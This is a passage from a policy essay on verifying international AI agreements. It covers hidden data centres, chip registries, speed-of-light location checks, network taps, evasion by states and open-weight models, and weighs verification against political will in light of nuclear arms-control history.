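These estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined government might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether chips could be hidden on the sea floor, though it is unclear whether anyone could build there at the necessary scale. However, intelligence agencies may be better at finding data centres than public research suggests.

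### Checking what the chips are doing

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a closed deal might be enough to limit the number of very large data centres. Limiting what those data centres do would need an open deal, and their owners have many secrets to protect, including their models' weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may become increasingly interested in data centres, so a detailed inspection report could also serve as a list of targets. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) adds that better AI helps inspectors detect cheating but worsens the trade-off in one respect, because it also helps them infer other secrets from the same data.

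Ansari's review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Another review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six layers of verification that could back each other up. The table's entry on prototypes comes from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by Amodo, which builds verification equipment and so has an interest in the subject.

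| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether a known site matches its owner's declaration | Usable now, but slow and labour-intensive |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site runs large computers continuously | Usable now for rough detection |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Potentially any violation | Usable now, with uncertain results |
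| Chip registry | Where each chip is supposed to be | Needs engineering, not new science |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip really is | Software version needs engineering |
| Network taps, with some work run again as a check | Whether a data centre did only what its owner declared | Pilot under way on one rack of chips |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | No working prototype |
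| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether training went as declared | Early research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Nothing by itself, but a large training run could not start without it | Proposed only |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a signal from a server within 5 milliseconds, it can't be more than 750 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

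Network taps are an attempt to avoid the trade-off. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later demand the data behind a random sample, which is checked in a secure facility without the inspectors reading it. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, a sample of 3,200 records would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this. The device would not stop a secret training run, but it should make the results hard to get out through the network.

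Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Making one that a hostile government can't defeat would be harder. Scher and Thiergart assume in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that states might spend billions of dollars evading verification. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Another startup, Lucid Computing, has begun tests of this kind, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat its equipment.

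Even a perfect record of a training run would not show how dangerous the resulting model was. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no equivalent test that experts on both sides would accept. An inspector can establish that a run stayed below 10²⁴ operations, but governments would have to decide separately whether that limit was low enough.

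### Why the checks may get harder

Every method based on counting chips becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. If the number needed for a dangerous capability halved each year, a developer who needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,250 in three years, and the site housing them would no longer stand out in satellite images. Negotiators could lower the cap on chips each year, but inspectors would then have many more buildings to consider. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

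Developers may not need to put the chips in one building. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using computers on different continents linked at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but if the technique also works for the largest ones, a government could spread a forbidden training run over dozens of unremarkable sites.

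Smuggling undermines chip registries. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of China. The industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November 2026 it promised tighter export safeguards, shortly before Congress was due to ask how its chips had reached China (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*). If a company and its own government have lost track of some chips, an international registry would have the same gaps.

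Models that anyone can download are a bigger problem, because inspectors cannot recall them. Someone who has one can skip the stage of training that uses the most computing and improve the model with a little more. Scher and colleagues propose capping this additional training at 10²³ operations, but the 100 chips in the container could reach that in 29 days. Using the model takes far less computing. Verification could slow the development of more dangerous models, but it can do little about those already released.

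### Verification first, or political will?

Baker and colleagues argue that a disaster or a near miss could persuade rivals to cooperate on AI, but perhaps only if they could check on each other. The tools for checking would therefore have to exist before the crisis. Ansari cites estimates that meters built into chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in earnest now, they would be in widespread use between about 2032 and 2034.

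Nuclear history gives this view some support. After an earlier proposal for a freeze failed, the superpowers agreed to limit missiles in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman argue that this agreement was possible because each side had become more confident that it could monitor the other from outside. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) looks at three kinds of nuclear treaty and finds that the strongest verification system for each has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems did fail.

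Altmann thinks that for autonomous weapons "the main problem is the political will", and says that governments have sometimes called a treaty unverifiable as a pretext for opposing it. Verification was a major issue when the US Senate rejected the comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1999. The US government then commissioned scientific studies of verification, which appeared in 2002 and 2012, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that two sides must be open to a deal in principle before it is worth asking how to enforce one. Daley points out that when Washington and Moscow argued over the number of inspections in 1963, each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept, and no scientist had calculated the right number.

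Coe and Vaynman would reply that politicians find it hard to accept arms control because the trade-off is usually severe. But politics also affects how severe it looks. In their account, the talks on intermediate-range missiles succeeded on the second attempt because both sides now saw inspections as less dangerous. Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably contributed more to that change than any new instrument. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) similarly argues that new leaders or unrest at home can create openings for arms control.

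The Geneva talks support Altmann's view. He observed in 2024 that verification had not yet become a prominent issue there. In November 2026 Russia rejected even a mention of prohibitions, and better verification technology, such as an improved drone recorder, would not have changed its position.

Lack of verification is a more plausible obstacle to limits on AI training. Cankaya and colleagues quote an interview in which Vice President Vance, asked about a pause, said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Reliable checks would address that worry, but they would not persuade a government that wanted to stay ahead whatever its rival did. The United States and China have never negotiated such a limit, so it is hard to tell whether either would accept one if compliance could be checked.

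Research on verification would be one way to find out whether distrust is what keeps governments from accepting limits on AI. In July 2026, leading figures from the main AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing AI development, Amodo reports. In November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers discussed in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust (Shih, Song et al., 2026). Such work would be a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and neither government would have to accept a limit first. A government that says it can't trust its rival, but won't help develop a way of checking, probably has another reason for refusing limits.
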